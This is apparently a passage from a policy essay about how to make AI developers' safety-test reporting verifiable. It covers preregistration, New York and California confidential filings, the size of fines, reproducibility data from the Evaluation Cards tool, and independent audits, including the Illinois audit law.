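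The most serious objection is that AI companies usually benefit from finding no danger, while preregistration in psychology is meant to stop researchers from finding effects that don't exist. A company could register a weak test, run it as planned and accurately report a low score. Drug trials have the same problem when they are too small to detect a rare harm. A registry would expose the weak plan to criticism, but someone would still have to set a minimum standard, perhaps using a checklist such as STREAM.

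Testers also need freedom to look for dangers that nobody predicted. Vaccaro's template allows this by labeling such work exploratory. A company should still report an alarming exploratory result, because it is a reason for more testing even if it proves nothing.

Nobody can yet require developers to use the template. Vaccaro calls on conferences, journals and funders to require it, as medical journals did with registration of drug trials in 2004. But an AI company doesn't need a journal, because it can publish a system card on its own website.

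### Who would hold the full file?

For AI, the closest thing to the FDA's file on a drug is the model report that the AI Office receives, which gives a company's account of its tests but not the underlying data. State offices in California and New York receive even less. Every three months, they ask for summaries of risk assessments on internal use, and both states keep these confidential.

Secrecy is defensible for details that would help attackers, but New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2028, and researchers could not use these to check a system card. The office can share the reports with other government bodies, but regulators in other states may still not see them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through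 an existing platform for financial regulators.

Regulators would also need staff to read a full file. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general has since set up a separate enforcement unit. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running the office, so money need not be the limit, but the office will compete with those companies for the same experts. NHTSA, for example, had the reports on GM's ignition switch but too few trained people to understand them.

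An office this small could require companies to keep complete logs and then inspect a few tests chosen at random, but it should not ask for every log. Companies would risk being caught if they discarded bad runs, and no one would have to read all the logs.

### Are the fines large enough?

New York's law counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For the smallest such company, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU could fine the same company 3 percent, or $15 million. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) allows up to $3 million for each later violation, a small sum for a company that expects to earn billions from a model. California's lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it.

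The US law requiring drug trial results to be reported suggests that the size of a fine matters less than whether anyone expects to pay it. The EU's food-safety rule avoids this problem by automatically delaying an application when a study is missing from the register. An AI law could copy this rule only if companies needed something from the regulator before releasing a model, and at present they mostly don't.

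New York law may offer a way to enforce a registry of AI safety tests. From January, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. If lawmakers also required it to list planned safety tests, a company that left one out could risk losing its right to operate in the state.

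A delay would hurt an AI company much more than a pesticide company, because a rival may release a better model within months. Even a two-week delay would probably be enough for a company to take seriously, and it would do less damage than a longer one to an honest company that forgot a form.

### Can outsiders rerun the tests?

Few outsiders repeat AI tests in a way that allows comparison with the original results, although these tests should be easier to check than drug trials. Outsiders can put the same questions to a released model in an afternoon, but they can't repeat a trial with 8,000 patients.

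*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers test results into a standard format. Each card links a score to the exact test that produced it and flags missing information. The tool covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results from 635 tests, which cover much more than safety.

Only one organization had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a test. Most entries (96.5 percent) lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the tester allowed in the model's answers. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave about one in six of them.

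When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent margin in 51.9 percent of cases. Selective reporting could cause these differences, but different test settings would too, and nobody can tell which caused them without knowing the settings.

Evaluation cards are already in use, unlike most other proposals for AI reporting, but they have a large gap. Reuel and colleagues left out decisions such as pilot runs and advance commitments because evaluators would have had to enter them by hand, which had caused earlier tools to fail. The cards can show that a score lacks context, but not that it was the lowest of ten scores, and they don't include unpublished results.

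A related proposal, the audit card, would report an evaluation's scores along with who the testers were, what access they had and whether they had a conflict of interest. This would help readers judge a company-funded review like the Martin report on Vioxx, but it relies on someone having done an audit.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent experts should verify companies' safety claims using confidential information, including training records and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. Current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

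Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, and other organizations that test AI models, some of which would gain work if audits became standard. Their main argument is still sound. Many details have to stay confidential, so publication alone can't show whether a company withheld a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit can become a box-ticking exercise, and that a company that pays for its audit can look for a lenient auditor, who has a reason to keep the client happy. They propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a public body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects American accounting firms. Keeping findings current is harder, because a change to the model can make them misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that findings should expire when the conditions behind them change.

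Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

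These rules would have ruled out some of the worst conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, not whether its test scores are right. An auditor could find that a company had run every test it promised without learning that it ran one of them ten times. Anyone with the test logs could count the runs, but the Act's list of what an audit report must cover does not mention them.
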